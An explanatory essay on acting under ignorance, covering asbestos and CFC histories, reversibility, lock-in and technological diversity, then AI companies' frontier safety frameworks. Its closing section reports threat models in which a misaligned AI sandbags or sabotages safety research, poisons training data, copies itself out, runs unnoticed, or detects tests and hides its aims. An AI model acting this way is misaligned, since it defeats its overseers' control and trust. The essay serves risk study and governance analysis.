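Monitoring cannot detect an illness that has not had time to develop, however large the sample. Suppose 100,000 new people a year start working with a material, and 1 in 1,000 of them develops cancer 30 years later. A perfect cancer register would show no extra cases for three decades and then 100 a year. If the government banned the material as soon as it saw the first 100, about 2,900 more people who had already been exposed would still fall ill.

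Changes in factories made the harm from asbestos harder to prove. According to the European Environment Agency, the claim that disease came from old conditions that employers had since improved dates back to 1906. Proving each improvement inadequate would take decades more, and by then employers could point to a newer one. The Agency also found that nobody monitored workers' health systematically, despite recommendations for mortality studies between 1898 and the 1920s, when the methods already existed.

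Scientists can shorten the wait by measuring exposure instead of illness, as the Swedish chemists did when they found PBDEs accumulating in milk. But a rising concentration doesn't show that a chemical is harmful, so officials still need to either use animal tests or act on persistence and accumulation alone, as they can under REACH.

### Cost, false alarms and delay

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that critics have dismissed general monitoring as too expensive and unfocused. Wintle and colleagues accept that scarce money should often go to known problems first, but they point out that volunteers make many surveys cheap per observation and that researchers leave vast amounts of their data unanalysed. Publishing those data would cost far less than a new programme and would let others look for patterns that the original team had no reason to seek.

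False alarms are a harder problem. If analysts track 1,000 unchanging quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will flag about 50. They can require stronger evidence for each flag, but will then miss more real changes. It is better to treat a flag as a reason to look for separate evidence. If they test each quantity in two independent records, only 2 or 3 of the 1,000 will be flagged in both by chance. Montzka and colleagues did something similar when they compared results from several instruments, the two hemispheres and the Mauna Loa samples before drawing a conclusion.

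Governments can also use monitoring to put off a decision, because they can always wait for another year of data. The Agency recommends deciding in advance whether controls should come before or after further research, and commends Britain's Swann Committee on antibiotics in animal feed for stating this. Wintle and colleagues likewise want managers to say beforehand which readings will trigger which actions. The response to CFC-11 was quick partly because governments had already banned it, so evidence of new production was evidence of a breach, and nobody had to argue first about whether the gas was dangerous.

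### Records that are ending

In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The ozone layer was recovering at the time, and a government looking for savings may find the monitoring network easiest to cut during a recovery.

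The United States has cut several other programmes. NOAA reduced weather balloon launches after layoffs in early 2025 (Pillion, 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*). The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the cuts to removing bolts from a steel building, because nobody knows how many can go before the structure becomes unsafe. In 2026 the government decommissioned a system of deep-water sensors off Alaska, a state with a multi-billion-dollar fishing industry (Dobbyn, 2026, *Alaskans Reel From the Loss of National Science Foundation Ocean-Monitoring Instruments*). The government also ended support for NOAA's Arctic Report Card, which had tracked the region for 20 years (ABC News, 2026, *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report*). The instruments may keep running after this last cut, but scientists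 lose a regular occasion to put their readings together and notice what has changed.

Long records are hard to replace because the precision of the trend estimated from them grows faster than their length. If yearly readings vary randomly around a steady trend, the error in the estimated trend is inversely proportional to the record's length raised to the power of 1.5. A 40-year record therefore gives an error one-eighth as large as a 10-year record from the same instrument. If a government closes a station after 40 years and later opens another elsewhere, scientists may have to wait decades to regain the same precision. They can still use much of the old record if they reopen the same site, or if they run the old and new instruments side by side for a few years to measure the difference between them. Running both requires someone to pay for the new instrument before the old one closes.

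## Do diverse, flexible and reversible technologies limit harm from surprises?

Monitoring can show that a product does harm, but this protects people only if they can then stop using it. That is often difficult because of the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easy to change only before people know what needs changing. His example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

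Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults are easy to discover and cheap to correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma. This meant, in a phrase that Stirling quotes, "being ready to reverse a decision should the worst occur". He later listed four signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital, and depends on infrastructure with no other use. A nuclear power station has all four. Most of its cost is in construction, so closing it early saves little, whereas closing a gas-fired station saves the cost of fuel, which is most of the total.

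Regulators can sometimes act in time to limit harm. France was able to ban tributyltin paint on small boats early enough for its oyster beds to recover, because boat owners could buy other paint. The European Environment Agency points out that restrictions on asbestos, CFCs and PCBs spurred companies to develop alternatives. Estimates of the cost of change will therefore be too high if they leave out such innovation.

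### What is the ability to stop worth?

Economists had already found a way to value reversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland is worth €100 million. There is a 40% chance that the forest contains valuable species. Keeping it is worth €150 million if it does and €20 million if it doesn't, or €72 million on average, so an official who must decide today will clear it. Suppose instead that she can wait a year for a survey, at a cost of €10 million in lost crops. She will then keep the forest if the survey finds valuable species and clear it if not, which is worth 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 − 10 = €110 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth €10 million more than the best choice she could make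 today. Economists call this gain the *quasi-option value*, or often just the option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the official compares only averages.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between technologies. Suppose an irreversible technology yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of a hazard that turns the second period's benefit into a loss of 60 units. A reversible technology yields 7 units per period, but its users can stop using it without loss if the hazard appears.

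| Technology | Total if there is no hazard (80%) | Total if there is a hazard (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Reversible | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 12.6 |

The reversible technology is better here, but only because the hazard is fairly likely. If the hazard's probability is *q*, the irreversible technology is worth 20 − 70*q* and the reversible one 14 − 7*q*, so the reversible one is better only if *q* is above about 9.5%. If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, it would be better at any probability above 1%. The case for reversibility therefore depends on the hazard's probability and the size of the loss, and an official facing ignorance has no sound basis for estimating either.

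The example also assumes that people act once they notice the hazard, which British ministers were slow to do with BSE. Suppose the reversible technology would cause the same loss of 60 if its users carried on. If they never stopped, its expected value would fall from 12.6 to 0.6. It beats the irreversible technology only if its users stop in time in at least 45% of the cases where there is a hazard.

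Stopping a technology may not undo its effects. Governments could end CFC production but could not recover the gas already in the air. Officials therefore have to assess separately whether people can stop using a technology and whether the damage will then repair itself.

### When waiting teaches nothing

OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. In the forest example, a survey that couldn't detect the valuable species would leave the official €10 million worse off and no better informed. This is a serious limitation for unlisted harms, because nobody knows which survey to order.

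Sometimes people can learn what a technology does only by using it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear if new information comes only from an irreversible commitment, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A government could first permit release in a few fields, which would limit the damage from a mistake but also make a rare or slow effect harder to detect.

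Precautionary measures can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions may be impossible to recover if warming proves mild, while warming may be impossible to reverse if governments wait. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. It is more useful to ask how long it would take to restore what was lost, and at what cost, which distinguishes minor losses such as a harvest from serious ones such as the extinction of a species.

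Economists have little evidence of how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. A survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa suggested a much larger effect, though only 158 people took part. They implicitly wanted compensation for committing now rather than a year later, when they would know more, and the amount came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Both studies concern outcomes that the researchers could describe, so neither shows the value of staying flexible against a harm that nobody has imagined.

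### How one technology takes over

People can make a technology hard to abandon without deciding to. As more of them use it, engineers improve it, suppliers cut their costs and workers learn the skills it requires, which gives the next buyer more reason to choose it. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur showed how a market can become *locked in* to one product through this process, even if another would have been better in the long run.

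The economist Robin Cowan called the two kinds of product hares and tortoises. Suppose the hare is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while the tortoise starts at 8 and would gain 3 with each sale. The first buyer chooses the hare. The second does too, because the hare is now worth 11 and the tortoise is still worth 8. After ten sales the hare is worth 20. Ten sales of the tortoise would have raised its value to 38, but no individual buyer had a reason to choose it while the hare was worth more.

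Stirling, in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, reviews cases that economists have proposed of inferior technologies becoming dominant, including the QWERTY keyboard, VHS video cassettes and the light-water nuclear reactor, whose early lead Arthur linked to the US Navy. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute several of these cases and doubt that markets often settle on inferior products. Stirling concedes that conclusive evidence is hard to find, because it depends on how well the rejected technology would have turned out.

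The precautionary case against lock-in does not depend on Arthur's claim about inferior products. Even if light-water reactors were the best choice on every known criterion, a country with no other source of electricity could not easily shut them down if a hidden fault came to light, so lock-in would increase the harm from the surprise. Prices can strengthen lock-in. According to the European Environment Agency, the market prices of asbestos, CFCs and PCBs left out the damage these substances did to health and the environment, which helped keep technically superior substitutes off the market.

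### A measure of diversity

The European Environment Agency also bases its case for diversity on these three products, each of which came close to a worldwide monopoly in its uses. It argues that any one surprise will be smaller when several technologies compete to meet a need, and it presents this diversity as a form of insurance against societal ignorance, where nobody has the knowledge.

To apply this advice, officials need to know when one mix of technologies is more diverse than another. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, identifies three ingredients. *Variety* is the number of options, *balance* is how evenly people use them, and *disparity* is how different the options are from one another. He combines them in an index:

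D = the sum, over every pair of options, of *d* × *p*₁ × *p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two options in the pair, and *d* is the disparity between them, which ranges from 0 for identical options to 1 for completely different ones. A single technology scores 0, and every mix scores below 0.5.

| Electricity mix | Shares | Disparity of each pair | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five very different sources | 20% each | 1 | 0.40 |
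| Three very different sources | One-third each | 1 | 0.33 |
| Three very different sources, one dominant | 90%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Three similar fossil fuels | One-third each | 0.2 | 0.07 |

Counting sources alone would rate the last three mixes as equally diverse. The index also depends on judgements about disparity. If a planner sets the disparity between the fossil fuels at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the bottom mix scores 0.10 and overtakes the one above it. Stirling accepts this and offers the index as a way to compare the results of different people's judgements, not as an objective measurement.

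He also weighs diversity against performance. Suppose that one power source scores 10 and a completely different one scores 8. If the better source has a share *p*, the value of the mix is

V = 10*p* + 8(1 − *p*) + δ × *p*(1 − *p*)

where δ is the importance the planner attaches to diversity. If δ is 2 or less, the best mix contains only the better source. If δ is 4, the better source should have 75%, and if δ is 20, it should have 55%. No data can supply δ. It partly reflects how much the planner trusts the scores of 10 and 8, and someone who trusted them completely would have little reason to pay for a hedge.

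Because diversity sounds good, people can also use it to promote a product they favour for other reasons. Stirling gives the example of the British nuclear industry, which did this when the government privatised electricity supply around 1990. Diversity is a property of the whole electricity mix, so an extra nuclear station increases it in a country that burns mostly coal but reduces it in France, where most electricity is already nuclear.

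### Would five technologies have done less harm than one?

Suppose each new technology has an independent 10% chance of a hidden hazard. A country that relies on one technology has a 10% chance of a bad surprise. If it divides its use equally among five, the chance of at least one surprise rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that all five have hazards is only 0.001% (0.1⁵). Diversifying therefore makes a surprise more likely, but it will usually affect only a fifth of the country's use.

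Whether this reduces the expected harm depends on how damage grows as a technology is used more widely. Suppose one technology supplies the whole country, and a hazard in it causes 100 units of damage.

| How damage grows with use | Expected damage, one technology | Expected damage, five technologies |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | 10 |
| With the square of use | 10 | 2 |
| Any use at all causes the full damage | 10 | 41 |

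If damage is proportional to use, each of the five can cause only 20, but there are five chances of it, so the average doesn't change. If damage grows with the square of use, each can cause only 4, and diversity cuts the expected total by four-fifths. If even a small amount of use causes the whole damage, as might happen with an organism that escapes and multiplies, diversity makes things worse because any of the five could cause it. The Agency is right that each surprise would be smaller, but that isn't enough to show there would be less harm.

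CFCs probably belong in the second row, at least over Antarctica. One of the reactions that destroy ozone there begins when two chlorine monoxide molecules collide, so its rate rises with the square of their concentration. With a fifth as much chlorine monoxide, the reaction would run at a twenty-fifth of the speed. Asbestos is closer to the first row, because risk assessors usually assume that the number of cancers is roughly proportional to dose. If builders had divided their use between asbestos and four other materials, fewer people would have died from asbestos, but the other four might have been hazardous too.

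Diversity has a clearer advantage once a hazard is known. A country that loses a fifth of its electricity can ration power and run its other stations harder, while one that loses all of it cannot run its hospitals, water pumps or telephones. The damage therefore rises much faster than the share of the service lost. Officials who receive a warning can also withdraw one product of five quickly and on modest evidence, but they are likely to demand near-certainty before withdrawing the only one.

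### Flaws in common

The chance that all five technologies fail is tiny only if their hazards are independent. If half of each technology's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all five share, the chance that they all fail is about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high as it would be with independent hazards.

In 1970, American maize growers discovered a flaw shared by most of their crop. Seed companies sold many different hybrids, but about 85% of the crop carried the same "Texas" cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. Breeders liked it because it stopped plants from producing pollen, which saved pulling off the tassels by hand. A new strain of a leaf fungus attacked plants with this cytoplasm and destroyed about 15% of the national harvest. Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness nearly a decade earlier, but American breeders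 hadn't expected it to matter in the United States.

An analyst who treated the crop as a hundred equally popular and completely different hybrids would have scored it at almost 0.5 on Stirling's index, while one who sorted the same plants by cytoplasm would have scored it at no more than 0.13, and both could have calculated correctly. Analysts can measure disparity only on features they think to compare, so a high score gives little assurance against a flaw in a feature that nobody has considered.

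Reversibility worked better than diversity in this case. Seed companies still had lines with ordinary cytoplasm and went back to removing tassels by hand, so within about two years most of the crop was safe from the new strain. The same blight prompted the extra planting of 1971, which Hansen and Tickner count as a false alarm.

A substitute may share a flaw with the original product because manufacturers look for something that behaves like it. According to the European Environment Agency, companies first replaced asbestos with other fibrous minerals, some of which had fibres of a similar size and posed similar but much smaller risks. The first replacements for CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, though less severely, and regulators were perhaps too tolerant of them because they compared them with CFCs. The Agency recommends looking beyond chemicals that do the same job to other ways of meeting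 the need. These are less likely to have the old flaw, though they may have new ones. Swedish farmers, for example, kept animals healthy through better husbandry instead of routine antibiotics.

### The price of a mixed system

Diversity usually means using options that look second-best and giving up some economies of scale. Stirling cites nuclear power as an example. France built its reactors to a few standard designs, while American companies built many different ones and did worse. Engineers who build the same reactor repeatedly learn from each one, and operators can share parts, training and experience.

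Standardisation later caused problems for France. In late 2021 EDF, which runs the country's reactors, found corrosion cracks in safety pipes at one of its newest reactors, and then in others of the same and a related design. It had to shut reactors for inspection and repair after the pandemic had already delayed routine maintenance. Nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years. It could do this because its neighbours had other kinds of power station. One bad year doesn't prove that standardisation was a mistake, since it had made construction cheaper for decades, but the case shows that a country may rely on diversity that other countries pay for.

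Japan had a diverse mix of power stations. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor was shut, and most stayed shut for years. Gas, oil and coal stations replaced much of the lost power, which greatly increased spending on imported fuel and carbon dioxide emissions. The mix allowed Japan to stop using a technology that the public no longer trusted, although it hadn't prevented the accident.

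In 1986 the American physicist and science adviser Harvey Brooks, whom Stirling quotes, concluded that a system that costs more because it supports several technologies may still be more likely to survive shocks. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much extra a government should pay. In the expected-value calculations above, diversity is worth a great deal if damage rises steeply with use and the technologies are truly independent. Otherwise it is worth little or nothing.

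### Anticipation or resilience?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, predicting dangers and preventing them, with *resilience*, coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He favoured anticipation for well-understood dangers and resilience for unknown ones, because a defence against a predicted danger is often useless against a different one, whereas money, skills and spare capacity help against many. He therefore thought that demanding proof of safety in advance would make society less safe, because it would stop the experiments that help society learn and grow richer.

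Suppose a government has €100 million to spend and expects one disaster, which will cost €200 million. It has a list of ten equally likely disasters. It can buy complete protection against five of them at €20 million each, or spend the whole sum on an emergency service that halves the damage from any disaster, listed or not. If the disaster is certain to be on the list, both plans leave an expected loss of €100 million. If there is a 40% chance that it isn't on the list, the five defences have only a 30% chance of covering it, and the expected loss rises to €140 million. With the emergency service, the expected loss is still €100 million.

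Wildavsky's argument is strong where people can recover from a mistake. It fails for the women whose mothers took DES, because discovering the error could not reverse the damage to their organs. The people harmed by an experiment are also often not the people who gain from it. Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, suggest technical resilience against ignorance where the people affected share the same values, and add the precautionary principle where they don't.

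In practice, Wildavsky's resilience needs much the same conditions as the Agency's precaution. People can learn by trial and error only if the trials are small enough for them to survive a failure, several are under way at once, and someone can end the bad ones. A product that spreads across the world within a few years meets none of these. Wildavsky trusted markets to produce many small trials, but if Arthur is right about lock-in, a market can turn the first successful trial into a near-monopoly. A government may then have to restrict the leading product, or support its rivals, to preserve the variety that resilience depends on.

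Anticipation and resilience can also work together, as in the proposal to store the American swine flu vaccine of 1976 until it was needed. If an epidemic had come, some people would have caught the flu while waiting for their injections. Because none came, the vaccine could have stayed in the warehouse without harming anyone.

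## What do threat models of advanced AI leave out?

The companies that build the most capable AI models rely mostly on anticipation. They list catastrophes that a model might help cause, test whether it could, and add safeguards if so. They describe this method in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the twelve that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks now have legal weight. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

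### From a list of harms to a safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The table shows how the method's five steps apply to one harm from that policy. The second step uses a threat model, which describes how a system could lead to a named harm.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
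|---|---|---|
| Choose the kinds of harm | Chemical and biological weapons | People disagree about which harms belong on the list (ambiguity) |
| Write threat models | Someone with a science degree uses the model to make and release a known weapon | A route to harm is missing (ignorance) |
| Set capability thresholds | The model would help that person significantly | People disagree about how much help is too much (ambiguity) |
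| Test the model | Testers check whether it gives that much help | The results don't settle the question (uncertainty) |
| Add safeguards | Filters on dangerous answers, limits on access, protection against theft of the model | Nobody knows how often attackers will get past them (uncertainty) |

The policy has four thresholds. Two concern weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third concerns *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, used where they have enough access to do lasting sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that can automate research, above all research on AI itself. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure, it would instead improve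 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Anthropic originally attached required safeguards to each level of capability and promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

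This method can handle uncertainty. If testers disagree about how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, they can report a range, run more tests, and add safeguards in the meantime. Part of the work comes close to measuring risk in the strict sense, because engineers can count how often a filter fails against a fixed set of attacks. But real attackers adapt to the filter, so its failure rate in use is what Wynne would call indeterminate. The method has no similar way to handle ignorance, because a harm that nobody lists in the first two steps never gets a threshold, test or safeguard of its own.

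Testing is getting harder even for the harms that threat models list. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to such research were getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) finds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring loss of human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass. These are problems of uncertainty, since people know which outcomes they are trying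 to assess.

### Which harms get on the list?

Most of the twelve companies cover two to four kinds of harm, drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people, and loss of control. OpenAI and Meta say a harm should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy to be included. Each criterion helps a company concentrate on the worst dangers. But damage to the ozone layer would not have counted as plausible in 1950, because nobody had thought of it, and requiring a harm to be measurable excludes any that researchers haven't yet learned to measure.

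Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out AI that acts autonomously or copies itself. It says that studies of how likely this is are methodologically immature and often lack clear threat models. A company with less capable models may have good reasons to spend its effort elsewhere, but this reason would exclude almost any new danger, because research on it is nearly always immature.

Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the rest to the company's other policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has three threat models: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found it odd that cyberattacks were not among them. Mass unemployment is also missing, although many people would call it a catastrophe if it happened to them.

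These omissions are a matter of ambiguity, and Anthropic can't resolve them by testing its models. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that anyone who decides what counts as a "risk" also decides whose interests matter most. Denmark made much the same complaint when British regulators classed tolerant weeds as an agricultural problem. Companies have to choose which harms to study, because a team that studied fifty would study each badly, but they could explain their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% when Stelling and colleagues rated how well each framework justified what it left out.

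### Eight pathways and everything else

The August Risk Report is unusually explicit about what its list might miss. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out its structure. Anthropic names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could raise the odds of a later catastrophe:

- It could hold back effort on safety research, or actively sabotage it.
- It could plant hidden flaws in code, or corrupt training data, to help future misaligned models.
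- It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company.
- It could undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then divides the expected harm into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately

The middle term is a catch-all. Anthropic's argument that it is low, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", takes up about two of the 186 pages. The LessWrong essay calls the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and these are the ones it found. Anthropic lists four limitations of its analysis: abilities that models might be hiding, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations. None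 of them concerns a missing pathway. In February Anthropic had also named eight pathways and given about a page to others.

Writing the middle term down is still better than leaving it out, because readers can then see that it exists and ask about it. A serious search that finds no further pathways is also some evidence that no obvious ones exist. The evidence would be stronger if several teams searched separately. Suppose one team lists eight pathways and another lists six, with four on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's eight. If it has also found half of all pathways, there are twelve in total. The two lists contain ten different pathways, so two would be missing from both.

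Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next. The method would probably underestimate the number of missing pathways, because AI researchers read the same papers and tend to think of the same things. It also wouldn't show how dangerous the missing pathways are.

### Searching without a list

In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model do harm before malicious users can. They usually look for a particular harm, such as help making a nerve agent. In open-ended red-teaming, they look for anything harmful and sort what they find afterwards. Anthropic ran an early open-ended exercise in 2022, when about 300 paid testers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get its models to behave badly in any way the testers chose.

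Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve frameworks commit to this sort of search. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0% for a practice it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. These are their results on identifying risks.

| What they looked for | Scores |
|---|---|
| Coverage of known kinds of risk | Highest: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
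| A search for unknown kinds, such as open-ended red-teaming | All between 0% and 10% |
| Models of how each risk leads to harm | 4% to 41%, with Meta highest |
| Risk identification as a whole | 7% to 32%, with a median of 16% |

Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering kinds of harm it had not already identified.

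The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more than they promise. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for its 2022 exercise because its framework did not mention the practice, and the company might have dropped it. They also assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy. So the scores show only that outsiders could not have held any of the companies to a promise to look for unlisted harms.

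The European Union asks for more in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using evidence about their own model and similar ones. They then decide which of these are serious enough to assess. For each risk they select, they write scenarios of how it could come about. They must also run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

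This makes the search for new harms a duty, which is an advance on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. However, companies run the open-ended tests as part of assessing a risk they have already selected, so the tests are more likely to find a new route to a known harm than a new harm. Regulators can also check that a company has searched, but not how well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also warn that where their own catalogue lists few open problems, it is probably because researchers understand the area too poorly to say what the problems are.

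Open-ended testing also has limits that no rule can remove. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if the public holds 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Testers also have to recognise the behaviour as harmful. Unlike a solvent or a pesticide, a model may detect that someone is testing it and behave differently.

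### Writing disasters and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to deliberately enlarge the list. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". One group of people would write detailed stories about disasters in the second category. A separate group, experienced in pricing insurance, would estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the story with the revised total, and commission another.

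In one example, a terrorist asks an AI model for poisons that are cheap to make from ordinary ingredients, then makes five vials of a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory. The terrorist leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning, when nobody notices a person in gloves and a mask. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. This detail helps the estimators judge the damage and shows where someone could have intervened, for instance at the laboratory.

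Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by considering only past events. If imagined catastrophes would occur λ times a year and cost ξ on average, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of them anyway, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If λ is 1 in 200, ξ is €400 billion and π is a quarter, the shortfall is €1.5 billion a year.

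The calculation assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate. This is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months, although the model does allow new dangers to begin at different times. The calculation also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it down. It excludes slow, cumulative harms by design, so a gradual loss of human skills would not count.

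A more worrying assumption is that the estimators' errors average out to zero, even if they are wrong about any one story. Averaging the ozone forecasts made before 1985 would not have helped, because the models all had the same gap. For disasters that have never happened, the estimators won't learn from experience whether they share a gap too.

The proposal calls for estimates of both probability and damage, but the real exercise that inspired it dealt mainly with damage. An American government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers know how to estimate such damage from property values and wages. Probability is harder to estimate. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding details can only make it less likely. Partly for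 this reason, Carpenter and colleagues separate the scenario writers from the estimators, whom they expect to correct exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected dangers.

Their procedure would reduce ignorance but could not measure the ignorance that remained. The third category stays outside the total however many stories people write. In the model, each new story removes one event from that category, but a discovery can also add to it, as when the lacewing experiment revealed a route to harm that raised questions about other insects. Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the rest. Even so, the procedure would clearly improve on frameworks in which no company publishes a probability or severity score for any of its scenarios.

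### What is a clean test result worth?

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's analysis of misaligned AI in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

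The two judgements are consistent. Suppose that before any tests there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims which it conceals. If the tests would expose such aims nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would expose them only one time in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 4.5%, and so provides almost no evidence. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Many of its other claims are of the form "we would have seen signs of this, and we haven't". British ministers reasoned similarly about beef, but Anthropic, unlike them, has run many tests.

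The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change is a rare example of an institution allowing for the chance that its own reasoning is wrong. The change is small, and readers can't tell how Anthropic chose its size.

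Outside reviewers can correct a company's blind spots only if they see enough of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic withheld details from publication that could help other developers. Corning kept the recipe for its centrifuge tubes from Ana Soto for a similar reason. Unlike Soto, METR saw what was withheld, but other scientists can't check how METR interpreted it.

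Access can change a reviewer's conclusions. METR drew on this second project in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

### "These dangers have had names for decades"

Many people who work on AI safety would say that ignorance is the wrong thing to worry about. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine far cleverer than people would be the last invention we need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Researchers have also discussed engineered pathogens and automated cyberattacks for years. On this view, AI resembles BSE in 1988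 more than CFCs in 1950, because people have already identified the possible outcome but lack a sound estimate and the will to act on it.

The evidence from the frameworks supports much of this. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company that hasn't said what chance of a named catastrophe is too high has a lot to do on named dangers before it looks for unnamed ones. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods also concern a named danger, concealed misalignment. Better tests and published estimates would help with both problems.

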